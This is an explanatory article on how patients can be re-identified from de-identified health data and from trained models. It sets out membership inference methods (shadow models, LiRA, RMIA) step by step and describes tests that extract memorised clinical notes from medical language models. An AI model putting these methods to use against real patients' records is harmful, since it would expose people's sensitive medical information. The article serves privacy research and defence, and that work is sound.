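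They used both measures to prepare a Covid-19 survey of 18,903 people in Ontario for release to researchers. They reduced dates to months and ages to four bands, and removed household size. The average risk was then 7% for the first attack and 0.09% for the second. Both were below the 9% threshold that the European Medicines Agency and Health Canada use.

The second figure is tiny mainly because it is an average over all 13.4 million Ontarians, almost none of whom were in the survey. If the attacker knows that someone took part, it implies a risk to that person of more than 60% (0.0009 × 13,448,494 / 18,903), provided the attacker also knows all the details that the researchers treated as quasi-identifiers. These include ethnicity, smoking and medical conditions, so few attackers would know them all. Even so, the 0.09% is little reassurance to a participant whose sister knows that she took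 part.

### Errors and larger populations

These calculations assume that the attacker's facts match the record exactly, but people misremember dates and hospitals enter the wrong codes. An exact search on a wrong month will miss the right record and may find someone else's. The attacker can allow for errors, as the Melbourne team did with the shifted Australian dates, but looser searches return more false matches. In the worked example, allowing a month either side triples the number of false matches.

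*A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) gives a model for estimating how well imperfect matching works in large populations. It covers matching on a few items from a long list and matching on noisy information, such as a second X-ray of the same person, as well as exact matching. One of its two parameters measures how far the attacker's information narrows down the candidates on average, and the other measures how unevenly people divide into groups that share the same details. The researchers fit both to results from small tests and then extrapolate to larger populations. If a technique correctly identifies 99% of people among 100 candidates and 80% among 1,000, the model predicts that it will identify about 21% among 10,000.

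The researchers used tests on a tenth of a population to predict results for the whole, with a typical error of about 5 percentage points for exact matching and 10 for noisy matching. Techniques that did about equally well among 100 people performed very differently among larger groups. A program that identified authors by their writing style got much worse beyond a few hundred candidates, but the model predicts that a Google face-recognition system would pick the right person from the entire world population 62% of the time. None of the tests used hospital records, so it is unclear whether patients' timelines would behave more like writing style or faces. The researchers also warn that a low average identification rate does not make a dataset safe, because even at 5% some people are identifiable.

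### Attackers' knowledge

All these estimates assume what the attacker already knows, and critics of the re-identification literature often object to this. *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices*, by the American think tank Future of Privacy Forum, points out that Sweeney's matches relied on other data and argues that they do not discredit de-identification. Collins also pointed out that the *Guardian*'s matches relied on other data. The worked example shows how little other data an attacker may need, but statistics cannot show how many patients have an acquaintance who knows that much and wants to find their record.

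UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) criticises the literature on re-identification as a whole for "a lack of hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" and for measuring risk in too many different ways. The cohort's board set up the committee after UK Biobank data appeared for sale online. The report proposes that UK Biobank and other research resources jointly commission external research, and calls for a statistical analysis that accounts for rare diseases, remote postcodes, participants' social media posts and the latest AI models.

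The complaint about rigour is unfair to Rocher and colleagues, who stated their assumptions and checked their predictions against real populations. The complaint about measures is justified, since the risk in the Ontario survey could be 0.09%, 7% or more than 60%, depending on what the attacker knows and the direction of the search. Hard evidence is scarcest on attackers, because none of these studies measured what relatives, employers or data brokers know about patients. The committee's proposed research would have to measure this to produce a realistic estimate.

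## Why a trained model retains individual records

The Australian claims data and the exposed UK Biobank files were lists of records, so an attacker could search them directly. A trained model instead consists of parameters, often millions of them, and can retain a patient's record only through the changes that record caused in the parameters during training.

### How training stores a record

To train a model, a program takes a batch of records, compares the model's predictions with what the records contain, and calculates the loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. It then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch, and repeats the process with the next batch. A full pass through the records is called an epoch, and developers often run several.

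Joan Pettifer's diabetes leaves almost no trace of her in the model, because thousands of other records also link insulin to diabetes and shift the parameters the same way. But nothing else in her record points to her hepatitis C, so training can reduce the loss on that diagnosis only by linking it to her particular combination of details. That link may persist if few other records shift the same parameters back.

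Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, measures this by leaving the record out:

memorisation = Pr[right answer, record in training] − Pr[right answer, record left out].

Training involves randomness, so each probability is the share of training runs that produce a model with the right answer. If models predict Joan's hepatitis C in 90% of runs with her record and 5% without it, the score is the difference, 0.85. For her diabetes, the figures might be 99% and 98%, for a score of 0.01.

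### A disease that appears once

Feldman argued that for many kinds of data, better training methods can't get rid of memorisation without making the model less accurate.

Suppose a hospital trains a diagnostic model on 100,000 patients, and one of them has a pattern of blood results that appears nowhere else in the data. Her doctors diagnosed a rare liver disease, though the other records would suggest ordinary hepatitis. If one person in 100,000 has this disease, about ten of the next million patients will have it, and the model will diagnose them correctly only if it has retained her case. If her results are instead a coincidence that happens to one person in ten million, retaining them is almost useless. The two possibilities look the same in the training data, because each would appear as a single record.

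Suppose that 1% of patients in a dataset have one of 1,000 uncommon diseases and another 1% have one of 100,000 highly unusual patterns.

| | Uncommon diseases | Freak patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Frequency of each kind | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Kinds that appear exactly once in training | 368 | 990 |
| Patients of those kinds in the next million | 3,680 | 99 |

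A model that ignored all 1,358 of these single cases could misdiagnose nearly 3,800 of the next million patients. Fitting them all would avoid those errors, but the model would also memorise the records of 990 people, which help almost nobody. No training method can pick out the 368 useful records, because nothing in the data distinguishes them from the rest.

Feldman's theorem puts a price on each single case that a model gets wrong. On average, it adds at least τ₁ to the model's error rate, where

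τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

Here n is the number of training records and α is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind of case. The ratio is the expected frequency of a kind that has been seen exactly once. In the example it is about 0.28/n, or 2.8 patients per million. Feldman also analysed a standard long-tailed distribution with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 records, in which about 17% of the records are the only one of their kind. The best achievable error rate is roughly 15%, and a model that fits none of these single records has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

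Avoiding memorisation barely reduces accuracy if few kinds of case have a frequency near 1/n, where n is the number of training records, so the argument depends on the data having a long tail of rare cases. Medical data probably does, because many diseases are rare. Feldman and a colleague also found some direct evidence in ordinary images. When they removed the memorised examples from standard collections, models trained on the remaining images were significantly less accurate. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), is more cautious and calls it unclear how far such theoretical results apply to typical datasets.

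The theorem also assumes that the model can learn the right answer only from the single record. A developer who starts with a model already trained on medical textbooks may not need the patient's record. The theorem covers only labels, so a diagnostic model has to retain the link between her blood results and her disease, which is much less than her whole record. Feldman cites later work showing that, for some kinds of data, near-best accuracy requires retaining information about the entire record.

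Preventing memorisation makes a model less accurate, particularly for unusual patients. Feldman calculated that, in a population of two groups, capping the memorisation score at 0.5 would raise error by about 1.5 percentage points in the group with 50,000 records and 3.5 in the group with 10,000. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the model, imposes a cap of this sort.

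### The gap between training and test error

Feldman also proved that the average memorisation score is effectively equal to the gap between a model's accuracy on its training records and its accuracy on new ones. Developers routinely measure this gap, and *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) showed how an attacker can exploit it.

Suppose a model diagnoses 98% of its training patients correctly and 90% of new ones. The attacker takes a patient whose diagnosis he already knows, asks the model for a diagnosis, and guesses that she was in the training data if the answer is right. He flags 98% of training patients and 90% of everyone else. Yeom and colleagues call the difference, here 8 points, the attacker's advantage. For any loss with a maximum value B, a slightly more general version of the attack has an advantage of exactly

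(average loss on new records − average loss on training records) / B.

A large gap therefore guarantees a leak, since even this crude attack works, but a small gap does not rule one out. If a model memorised ten of its 10,000 training patients completely and the rest not at all, its gap would be only 0.1 percentage points. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because a model could diagnose everyone correctly and still be more confident about the patients it trained on. Knolle and colleagues took steps to prevent overfitting, which a large gap indicates, and still found a few highly exposed patients in every medical dataset they tried.

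Yeom and colleagues proved that the gap between a model's performance on training data and on new data can be tiny even when nearly every patient is exposed. Their training algorithm hides coded answers in the model, and someone with the secret keys can use them to check whether a record was in the training data. Only a malicious developer would do this, so the proof shows that a small gap does not guarantee safety but reveals little about the risk from ordinary models.

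### Extraction, canaries and exposure

An attacker usually wants a record's content. For models that generate sequences, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definition of a successful extraction. A string s is extractable with k tokens of context (a token is a word or part of one) if s follows some k tokens in the training data, and the model outputs s when given those k tokens and made to choose the most likely next token at every step. For example, if the training data include "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable.

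*Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal, 2026) applies the same definition to patient timelines, in which the tokens are medical events. Under this definition, Joan's neighbour extracted her diagnosis by entering Joan's fall and hip operation and getting back hepatitis C.

A model can complete predictable text without having memorised it, so the 2022 study needed a control. Carlini and colleagues took passages from one model's training data and gave their openings to that model and to a second of similar size trained on different data. The first model completed 40% of the passages exactly. The second completed 6%, mostly number sequences and stock phrases. The researchers deliberately oversampled text that appeared many times in training, so 40% is far above the usual rate. They estimated that at least 1% of a larger model's whole training set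 was extractable.

The largest model completed 33% of the passages when given the first 50 tokens as context, and 65% when given the first 450. A stranger is unlikely to have 450 tokens of someone's medical notes, but someone who used to work at the clinic might.

Testers can avoid the problem of predictable text by planting random strings that a model could not work out from the rest of the data. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) used such strings, which they called canaries, in *The Secret Sharer*. In one test they put the sentence "The random number is 281265017" into 5 MB of financial news and trained a small language model on it. The model gave the planted number the highest probability of the billion possible nine-digit numbers, about 15 times that of the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit.

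Their measure of this effect is called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the real one).

With a billion possibilities, a canary ranked first has an exposure of about 30, one ranked thousandth about 20, and one in the middle of the list 1. An attacker guessing without the model would need about half a billion tries on average, but one who tried numbers in the model's order would find a canary with an exposure of 20 on about the thousandth try.

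A canary can rank first and still fail the extractability test. In this experiment, the model's most likely first digit was 0, so a user who let it finish the sentence would have got the wrong number. A more systematic search found a fully memorised canary in about 100,000 queries. The exposure scale also depends on the number of candidates, as *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) notes, so exposures from tests with different canaries are not directly comparable. Stibbe and colleagues attach one of two labels at random to each patient's timeline, so their canaries can score at most 1.

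Canaries are artificial, so Carlini and colleagues also trained models on the emails of individual Enron employees. The emails already contained ten credit card and social security numbers, and the researchers extracted three of them from the models.

### What makes memorisation worse

Repetition strongly increases memorisation, by an amount that depends on the size of the dataset. In *The Secret Sharer*, a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs completely memorised a canary that appeared four times. In Google's Smart Compose, which suggests endings for users' emails and was trained on billions of word sequences, a canary had to appear 10,000 times to reach an exposure of 10. Deleting duplicates can cut memorisation by up to ten times, according to a survey of older studies, *Language Model Behavior* (2023). A hospital can delete the second copy of a scan, but a patient's ten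 admissions for the same rare disease are separate records that the model should learn from.

Repeated passes through the same data also make memorisation worse. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained one model on a body of text for one pass and another on half of it for two passes, so both processed the same amount of text. Their membership attack had an AUC of 0.620 on the first model and 0.744 on the second. *EL-MIA* (2025) reports that AUC rose with the number of passes (epochs) for every attack tested.

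Stopping training early does not solve the problem. In *The Secret Sharer*, exposure peaked at the tenth epoch, when the model performed best on new text. Weight decay and dropout, two standard remedies for overfitting, did not measurably reduce exposure.

The evidence on model size is less consistent. In Carlini and colleagues' 2022 study, a tenfold larger model completed 19 percentage points more of the test passages. Tan, Mason and colleagues proved in *Parameters or Privacy* (2022) that adding parameters to a simple linear model makes membership easier to detect. But when Hayes and colleagues increased the training data in proportion to model size, the AUC for detecting membership showed no clear trend. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for one with a billion, and it never reached 0.7 under typical training conditions.

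Whether a model retains individual records may depend partly on how much room it has for each one. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025; since retitled *How much can language models memorize?*) trained models on data without any patterns, so that they could reduce the loss only by memorising. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. On real text, models memorised until they reached capacity, after which memorisation fell and they began to learn general patterns. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method on different models and found a capacity of about 0.8 bits per parameter.

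These figures give a rough capacity for a patient-timeline model that Stibbe and colleagues designed, with 49.5 million parameters for about 230,000 patients. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it has room for about 775 bits per patient, and at 0.8 about 170. Joan's year of birth, sex, state and four diagnoses take about 73 bits. The model could not hold all the patients' full histories, but it would have room for a few thousand of them. Trained on only 1,000 patients, as in the team's deliberately extreme first test, it would have room for at least 39,000 bits each. But capacity is only an upper limit, and a model with plenty of data will use much of it for general patterns.

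Medical datasets are small compared with the training sets of language models. The seven that Knolle and colleagues used had between about 16,500 and 480,000 records, while the largest training sets in Hayes and colleagues' study had 50 million examples.

### Why removing names does not stop it

De-identification does not change the part of training that causes memorisation. Removing Joan's name does not make her hepatitis C any easier to predict from the rest of her record, so the program corrects the parameters in the same way. Making her record more like other people's, for instance by deleting the rare diagnosis, would reduce memorisation, but then the model could not learn about the disease from her.

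Removing names limits what an attacker can extract. Names, telephone numbers and record numbers are arbitrary strings, like canaries, and a language model trained on raw notes could retain them. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues recommend filtering out such strings but warn that filters miss typos and unfamiliar formats. They also tried to find secrets automatically by training two models on separate parts of the data and removing sentences on which the models differed, but this missed some too.

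The patients whose records a model memorises are not always the easiest to re-identify. The UK Biobank volunteer's month of birth and operation date could single out her record, but a model could predict a common operation without memorising it. The record of a patient with a very rare disease is likely to be both memorised and easy to re-identify.

### Predicting who is exposed

Feldman's theorem holds for any training method and any dataset, but the extra error it gives for not memorising is an average over all the populations the dataset might have come from. It therefore cannot identify which patients a given hospital model has memorised. *SoK* describes nearly all records in the tail as likely to be memorised, though only some of them improve predictions, and the rest may be errors. A patient whose diagnosis a clerk entered wrongly could be among the most exposed, although the model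 would have retained the wrong diagnosis.

The theory also does not predict which attacks will work. Hayes and colleagues compared the passages of general text that their membership attack detected most easily with those they could extract, and found no correlation. Someone might therefore be able to confirm that a patient's notes were in the training data without recovering any of the text, or extract nearly all of another patient's notes even though a membership test barely detects them.

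## Membership attacks on diagnostic models

Researchers find out which patients a diagnostic model has memorised by attacking it and measuring what they learn. The model cannot output a patient's record, so an attacker has to infer from the confidence of its predictions whether that record was in the training data.

### Predicting genes from a warfarin dose

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but the right dose can differ tenfold between patients, and the wrong one can cause a stroke or uncontrolled bleeding. Researchers have built models that predict a patient's dose from age, height, weight, race, other medicines and variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. They often publish the model but keep the patients' data private. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) tried using such a model in reverse, to predict a patient's genetic variants from the dose.

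Researchers fitted a linear model that predicts a patient's dose, using data from 2,644 patients from an international consortium and holding out 853 others. Their attacker knows the patient's stable dose, some personal details such as age and weight, and how common each gene variant is. He enters each possible variant into the model, gives more weight to variants that are common and whose predicted dose is close to the real one, and picks the variant with the highest total.

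For VKORC1, the attack guessed the variant correctly for up to 58% of patients, about 5 points below a model built specifically to predict the gene. Always guessing the most common variant would have been right for 36%. For CYP2C9, the attack was no more accurate than always guessing the most common variant, which was right about 75% of the time.

However, the attack worked almost as well on the held-out patients. It was about 3 percentage points more accurate on the training patients, so roughly 19 of the 22 points it gained on VKORC1 came from a biological fact that holds for anyone who takes warfarin. The 3-point gap was not due to chance, since a gap remained when Fredrikson and colleagues divided the patients in 100 other ways. Jayaraman and Evans's comparison with imputation, which needs no access to the model, supports the same conclusion.

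Reza Shokri and three colleagues raised the same objection to such attacks in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016). They therefore studied only what a model reveals about patients in its training data beyond what it reveals about everyone else.

### Shadow models and the Texas hospital records

The attacker has a complete record and black-box access to a model. He trains several "shadow models" on similar data to imitate the one under attack. Because he knows which records he used to train each shadow model, he can train another program to recognise the probabilities that models typically return for records in their training data.

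One of the tests used a public file of hospital stays in Texas from 2006 to 2009. The researchers used Google's commercial machine learning service to train a model that predicted a patient's main procedure from details such as diagnosis, cause of injury, age and length of stay. Their attack distinguished training records from others with over 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the shadow models had trained on the target model's records.

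The attacked services gave customers little control over overfitting. A Google model trained on shopping records correctly classified 99.9% of its training records but only 65.6% of new ones. A developer who took more care to limit overfitting would leave less of it for this attack to exploit.

A 70% average also does not show how many patients an attacker could identify with confidence. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) repeated the attack on a model that classifies small photographs. It was right 59.6% of the time on average, but found only 0.3% of the members when allowed one false alarm per thousand non-members. A simpler attack, which flags every record on which the model has a low loss, was right about 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, where it should have been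 most reliable. Many photographs are easy to classify, so the model has a low loss on them whether or not it trained on them.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues solved this problem with the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which compares the model's confidence about a record with what would be normal for that record. For example, an attacker who has Joan Pettifer's chest X-ray and knows the correct diagnosis would compare the model's confidence in that diagnosis with what would be normal for that X-ray.

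1. He collects similar X-rays and trains many reference models (another name for shadow models) on random selections of them. Half of the selections include Joan's X-ray. Carlini and colleagues used 256 models for most of their tests.
2. He asks each reference model for its confidence p in the correct diagnosis and converts it to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, but their log-odds roughly follow a bell curve.
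3. He calculates the mean and standard deviation of the log-odds for the models that trained on Joan's X-ray, and again for those that did not. This gives him two bell curves.
4. He queries the hospital's model once with Joan's X-ray, and divides the height of the "with" curve at the resulting log-odds by the height of the "without" curve.

A ratio well above 1 is evidence that the X-ray was in the training data. In the invented example below, Joan's X-ray is unusual and another patient's is ordinary. All the standard deviations are 0.5, and the hospital's model is 90% confident about both patients.

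| | Joan's X-ray | Ordinary X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-odds with the X-ray in training | 2.2 (90% confidence) | 2.2 (90%) |
| Mean log-odds without it | 0.2 (55%) | 2.1 (89%) |
| Likelihood ratio | about 2,900 | 1.02 |
| AUC for this record | 0.998 | 0.56 |

The same 90% is strong evidence about Joan and almost none about the other patient. The last row uses Knolle and colleagues' formula for the AUC of a single record. For Joan, the means differ by 2, so the AUC is Φ(2 / √(0.25 + 0.25)) = Φ(2.83), or 0.998. For the other patient, the means differ by 0.1, so the AUC is Φ(0.14), or 0.56, only slightly better than guessing.

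Even a ratio of 2,900 does not prove that Joan was in the training data, because it multiplies the attacker's starting odds. If one in 100 of the people he might test was in the data, the probability that she was rises to about 97%, but if only one in 10,000 was, it rises to less than 25%.

On the photograph model, LiRA found 8.4% of the members at one false alarm per thousand non-members, against 0.3% for the older attack. But it takes a lot of computing, because the attacker has to train new models for each batch of people tested. In a version that needs less computing, the attacker trains only models without the target record and checks whether the real model is unusually confident about that record compared with them. This version found at most a fifth fewer members.

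*Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) introduced RMIA, an attack that needs much less computation still and can work with a single reference model that somebody else has already trained. The attacker works out how much more confident the target model is about Joan's X-ray than the reference model is. He does the same for several hundred other people's X-rays, and scores Joan by the share of them with a smaller gap than hers. The comparison matters because the target model may be more confident than the reference model about everyone.

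### Two public chest X-ray models

Knolle and colleagues used RMIA to test what an attacker with few resources could do. They attacked two chest X-ray models from a public software library. One was trained on CheXpert, a collection from Stanford Hospital, and the other on MIMIC-CXR, from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Their only reference model was a third one from the same library, trained on a different collection. They trained no models themselves and queried each target model once per image. They note that an ordinary computer without a graphics processor is enough for such an attack.

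The membership attack was tested on two models, one trained on CheXpert and one on MIMIC-CXR, using 25,000 images from each dataset. Images from the dataset a model was trained on counted as members, and images from the other dataset counted as non-members. The attack's AUC was 0.61 for the CheXpert model and 0.65 for the MIMIC-CXR model.

These figures may overstate how much the models retained about individuals, because members and non-members came from different hospitals. The attack could have succeeded partly by recognising which hospital an image came from. Knolle and colleagues acknowledge the difference and argue that a real attacker would face it too. They are right, but an attacker who already knows where a patient was X-rayed learns nothing new from identifying the hospital.

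Nolin-Lapalme, Sowa and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation*, trained two models on about a million electrocardiograms (ECGs) from the Montreal Heart Institute. They then trained a separate program to distinguish training patients from others using only the models' predictions. Its AUC was below 0.6 against held-out patients from the same institute, but above 0.95 against patients from two outside collections, MIMIC-IV and UK Biobank. Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues attribute the high figures to differences between the datasets, and count them as a privacy weakness. However, a program could achieve those figures by recognising Montreal's ECGs, without revealing anything about an individual patient. The result below 0.6 is better evidence about memorisation, although it is an average and might hide a few exposed patients.

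### An audit of individual patients

In their main experiment, Knolle and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing patients from the same dataset. They used seven datasets, covering several kinds of medical data.

| Dataset | Records | Patients | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,313 chest X-rays | 64,539 | 14 chest conditions |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays | 65,379 | 14 chest conditions |
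| EMBED | 360,159 mammograms | 19,429 | Breast density |
| FairVision | 28,542 retinal images | 28,542 | Eye disease |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | 16,523 skin images | Unknown | Whether a skin condition is a growth, and if so whether it is malignant |
| PTB-XL | 21,799 ECGs | 18,869 | Heart conditions |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 emergency visits | 201,213 | Admission to hospital |

The researchers trained 200 models for each dataset, each on a random half of the patients, and calculated an AUC for every record. The models had about 1.5 million parameters each, which is small by current standards, and diagnosed nearly as well as published ones. The researchers estimate that repeating all their experiments would take about 900 hours on one high-end graphics processor, so an attacker with suitable data could train many reference models.

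They divided the data by patient, so that each model trained on either all of a person's records or none. In early experiments they had divided it by record, which underestimated the risk to people with several similar records. A model that has seen five of a patient's six X-rays will be confident about the sixth anyway, so leaving it out of training makes little difference.

Each patient's score is the highest AUC among their records, because identifying one record is enough to reveal that the patient was in the training data. Taking the highest AUC also lets chance raise the score. With 100 models on each side, the AUC of a record that leaves no trace typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.04 by chance. Women in the mammogram dataset have about 18 images on average, so a woman's score could easily be 0.57 even if none of her images left a trace. But chance would not produce scores near 1.

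In every dataset, a small group of patients had scores close to 1, while the attack's average performance was close to guessing. Counting the members found at one false alarm per 10,000 non-members, as Carlini and colleagues recommend, did not adequately reveal the risk to these patients either. Knolle and colleagues conclude that developers should report the risk to each patient.

Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) are more sceptical about such attacks in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*. Their co-author Domingo-Ferrer doubts many claims about attacks on models. They tested LiRA on photographs, traffic signs and shopping records, and found that it was much weaker when developers took standard precautions against overfitting, and weaker still when developers started from a model already trained on other data. When 10% or less of the candidate records came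 from the training data, many more of LiRA's positive results were wrong. The records it flagged also changed considerably when the researchers retrained the models.

This is a good reason to distrust a single attack on a single model. It is a weaker objection to Knolle's scores, because a record with an AUC of 0.99 over 200 models stands out in nearly every model that trained on it. Knolle and colleagues also took precautions against overfitting. But Jebreel and Sánchez are right that an attacker sees only one model, and needs to know roughly how many of the candidates are members before trusting a positive result.

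### Larger models and sharper images

Knolle and colleagues then trained larger models on the skin images and counted how many patients had an AUC of 0.95 or more.

| Model | Image size in pixels | Patients with an AUC of 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Small residual network | 64 × 64 | None |
| Larger residual network | 64 × 64 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer | 64 × 64 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The same vision transformer | 128 × 128 | 1 in 10 |

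Residual networks and vision transformers are two common designs for image classifiers. Knolle and colleagues attribute the rise to the models' capacity, and the increase over the first three rows fits that explanation. But the largest increase is between two versions of the same transformer, one of which received sharper images. More detail in each image may make patients easier to tell apart, so the increase in the last row can't be attributed to model size alone.

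Two other choices could have affected the figures. The researchers reused the training settings they had tuned for small models, which may not have suited the larger ones. They also treated each image as a different person, because the dataset does not identify patients. If some people contributed several images, the true risk to them would be higher than the table shows.

The last model had been pretrained on more than 14 million ordinary photographs. Jebreel and Sánchez found that such pretraining protects training records, yet this model exposed the most patients. It was also much better at diagnosis than the residual networks, which fits Feldman's argument that accuracy on rare cases requires some memorisation. On the CheXpert X-rays, exposure also rose with model size, though to lower levels. There the transformers carried more privacy risk than the residual networks and diagnosed less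 well.

### Which patients are most exposed

To find out which patients bear the most risk, Knolle and colleagues compared the 1% of records with the highest AUCs in four of the datasets with the rest. Among the emergency visits, the share of patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, was 2.26 times as high in the top 1% as in the whole dataset. The ratio was 1.31 for Black patients and 1.18 for cancer patients.

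The differences were greater among the mammograms. Images with a finding suspicious for cancer were nearly 13 times as common in the top 1% as in the whole dataset, and images of extremely dense breasts were more than eight times as common. The models were trained only to predict breast density and were not given labels for suspicious findings. Most of the women had normal mammograms, so images with suspicious findings were unusual.

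Small groups were generally more exposed than large ones, but the correlation between group size and exposure was only weak to moderate. Knolle and colleagues warn that differences in breast density probably distort the comparison of racial groups in the mammograms. They also counted records rather than patients. Someone who often visits the emergency department contributes many similar records, which might explain part of the Medicaid figure. Being in the top 1% also doesn't necessarily mean a high AUC, since every dataset has a top 1%, including those where almost nobody is at serious risk.

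### What the attacker must already have

Kaissis, one of the study's senior authors, lists three requirements for the attack in the Technical University of Munich's press release *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026). The attacker needs access to the model, for example through a hospital network, and his own models trained on the same type of data. He also needs the record he wants to test, which he might get from a cyberattack. The standard form of the attack also requires the correct label, which for a model that predicts hospital admission is whether the patient was admitted.

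An attacker with all this already knows a good deal about the patient, so Knolle and colleagues tested how well the attack works with less information. For the emergency visits, they kept 20 of the 64 details the models use and set the others to zero. The 20 were age, sex, the patient's main complaints, and measurements from the first assessment such as temperature and blood pressure. For the ECGs, they kept a short section of the recording, or only one of its twelve channels. The attack was generally less successful, but its AUC was still high for some patients.

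A relative who sat beside the patient in the emergency department might know many of those 20 details, though probably not her exact blood pressure. The experiment removed information but left the remaining values correct, so it does not show how well the attack would work for someone who misremembers them.

### What membership reveals

Membership in a broad dataset reveals little, but Ben Glocker, another co-author, told Ruth Ntumba of Imperial College London that it can be "a direct signal of sensitive medical data" when the model was trained on a narrower group. His example is the immunotherapy model. All of its training patients had cancer, which their blood results alone would not reveal.

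In TUM's press release, Knolle gives a hypothetical example of the harm. A woman recovers from cancer and allows researchers to use her data. Years later, an attacker discovers that her data were used to train a tumour model. The information reaches an insurer, and she pays higher premiums without finding out why.

None of the seven datasets in the audit is limited to people with a single disease. Anyone who discovered that Joan's record was in MIMIC-IV-ED would learn that she had visited the emergency department of one Boston hospital, which someone with the details of that visit would already know. The audit is strong evidence that an attacker can detect some patients' membership, but the harm depends on applying the same attack to a model trained on a more sensitive group. Such models exist, though Knolle and colleagues did not attack one.

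### Protection during training

Knolle and colleagues also trained models on the ECGs and mammograms with differential privacy, which adds noise during training. Stronger protection (a smaller epsilon) lowered the attack's success for all patients. In most cases, the AUCs stayed below the theoretical maximum, but at the strongest setting, an epsilon of 1, some patients' AUCs exceeded it.

This does not contradict the mathematics, because the researchers set the limit for each record and many patients had several records. A woman with 18 mammograms gets much weaker protection than a woman with one. Knolle and colleagues conclude that full protection requires a limit for each patient, but they did not test one. They also chose the training settings for a very weak level of protection and reused them for the stronger levels, so the protected models could probably have diagnosed better.

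Federated learning, another common safeguard, does not help against this attack. It lets several hospitals train a model together without pooling their records, but the attack needs only the finished model.

The audit covered only classifiers. Knolle and colleagues expect the same attack to work on generative models with little or no change, but they leave open whether the risk would be as uneven for other kinds of attack. Measuring the risk patient by patient would also require training many large models. In Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, Knolle says he plans to study generative models for healthcare next.

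## Extraction from language models trained on clinical notes

An attacker can test a diagnostic model only with a record he already has. A language model generates text, so he can also prompt it for details he lacks, and it may output a passage from a patient's notes. Developers adapt language models to medicine in two main ways. Continued pretraining trains a general model to predict each next word in a large collection of medical text. Fine-tuning trains it on worked examples of a task, such as listing the diagnoses that fit a note.

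### Early tests on BERT

Lehman, Jain and colleagues reported an early, reassuring result in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021). They took MIMIC-III, a collection of de-identified notes from intensive care units in Boston, and filled in the missing patient names with invented ones. They then trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on these notes and checked whether it connected the names to the right illnesses.

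BERT is trained to predict words hidden in a passage from the words on either side. One probe gave BERT a sentence of the form "Joan Pettifer is a patient with [blank]" and looked at how highly it ranked her real conditions. Another probe trained a small classifier on the numbers that BERT computes for a name and a condition, to see whether they showed that the two belonged together. Neither recovered much, though Lehman and colleagues warned that more sophisticated attacks might.

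The result is weak evidence about current models, because BERT is a fill-in-the-blank model and does not naturally write text. In the usual extraction test, a model has to continue a training passage. *Exploring prompts to elicit memorization in masked language model-based named entity recognition* explains that this test cannot work on a fine-tuned fill-in-the-blank model, because the developer has replaced the part that predicts words with one that assigns labels. Fill-in-the-blank models may also leak less. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 comparison of clinical models in which fill-in-the-blank models revealed less about their training data than larger models that write text.

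### Continuing a patient's note

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, ran the usual test on several medical models that generate text. They gave each model the first 50 to 500 tokens of passages from its own training data and let it generate up to 500 more. They counted a passage as memorised if the output contained at least 30 consecutive tokens identical to the original. For comparison, they gave the same openings to general models without the medical training.

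| Model and medical training text | Tokens given | Cases memorised | Cases for a general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Me-LLaMA 13B, MIMIC-III notes | 50 | 15.3% | 0.1% |
| Meditron 70B, clinical guidelines | 50 | 21.8% | 1.2% |
| Meditron 70B, abstracts of medical papers | 50 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, Yale inpatient records | 50 | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, Yale inpatient records | 500 | 28.2% | 7.2% |

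The MIMIC-III notes used to train Me-LLaMA contained no names, but the model still repeated stretches of them in about one case in seven, as expected from the account of training in the earlier section.

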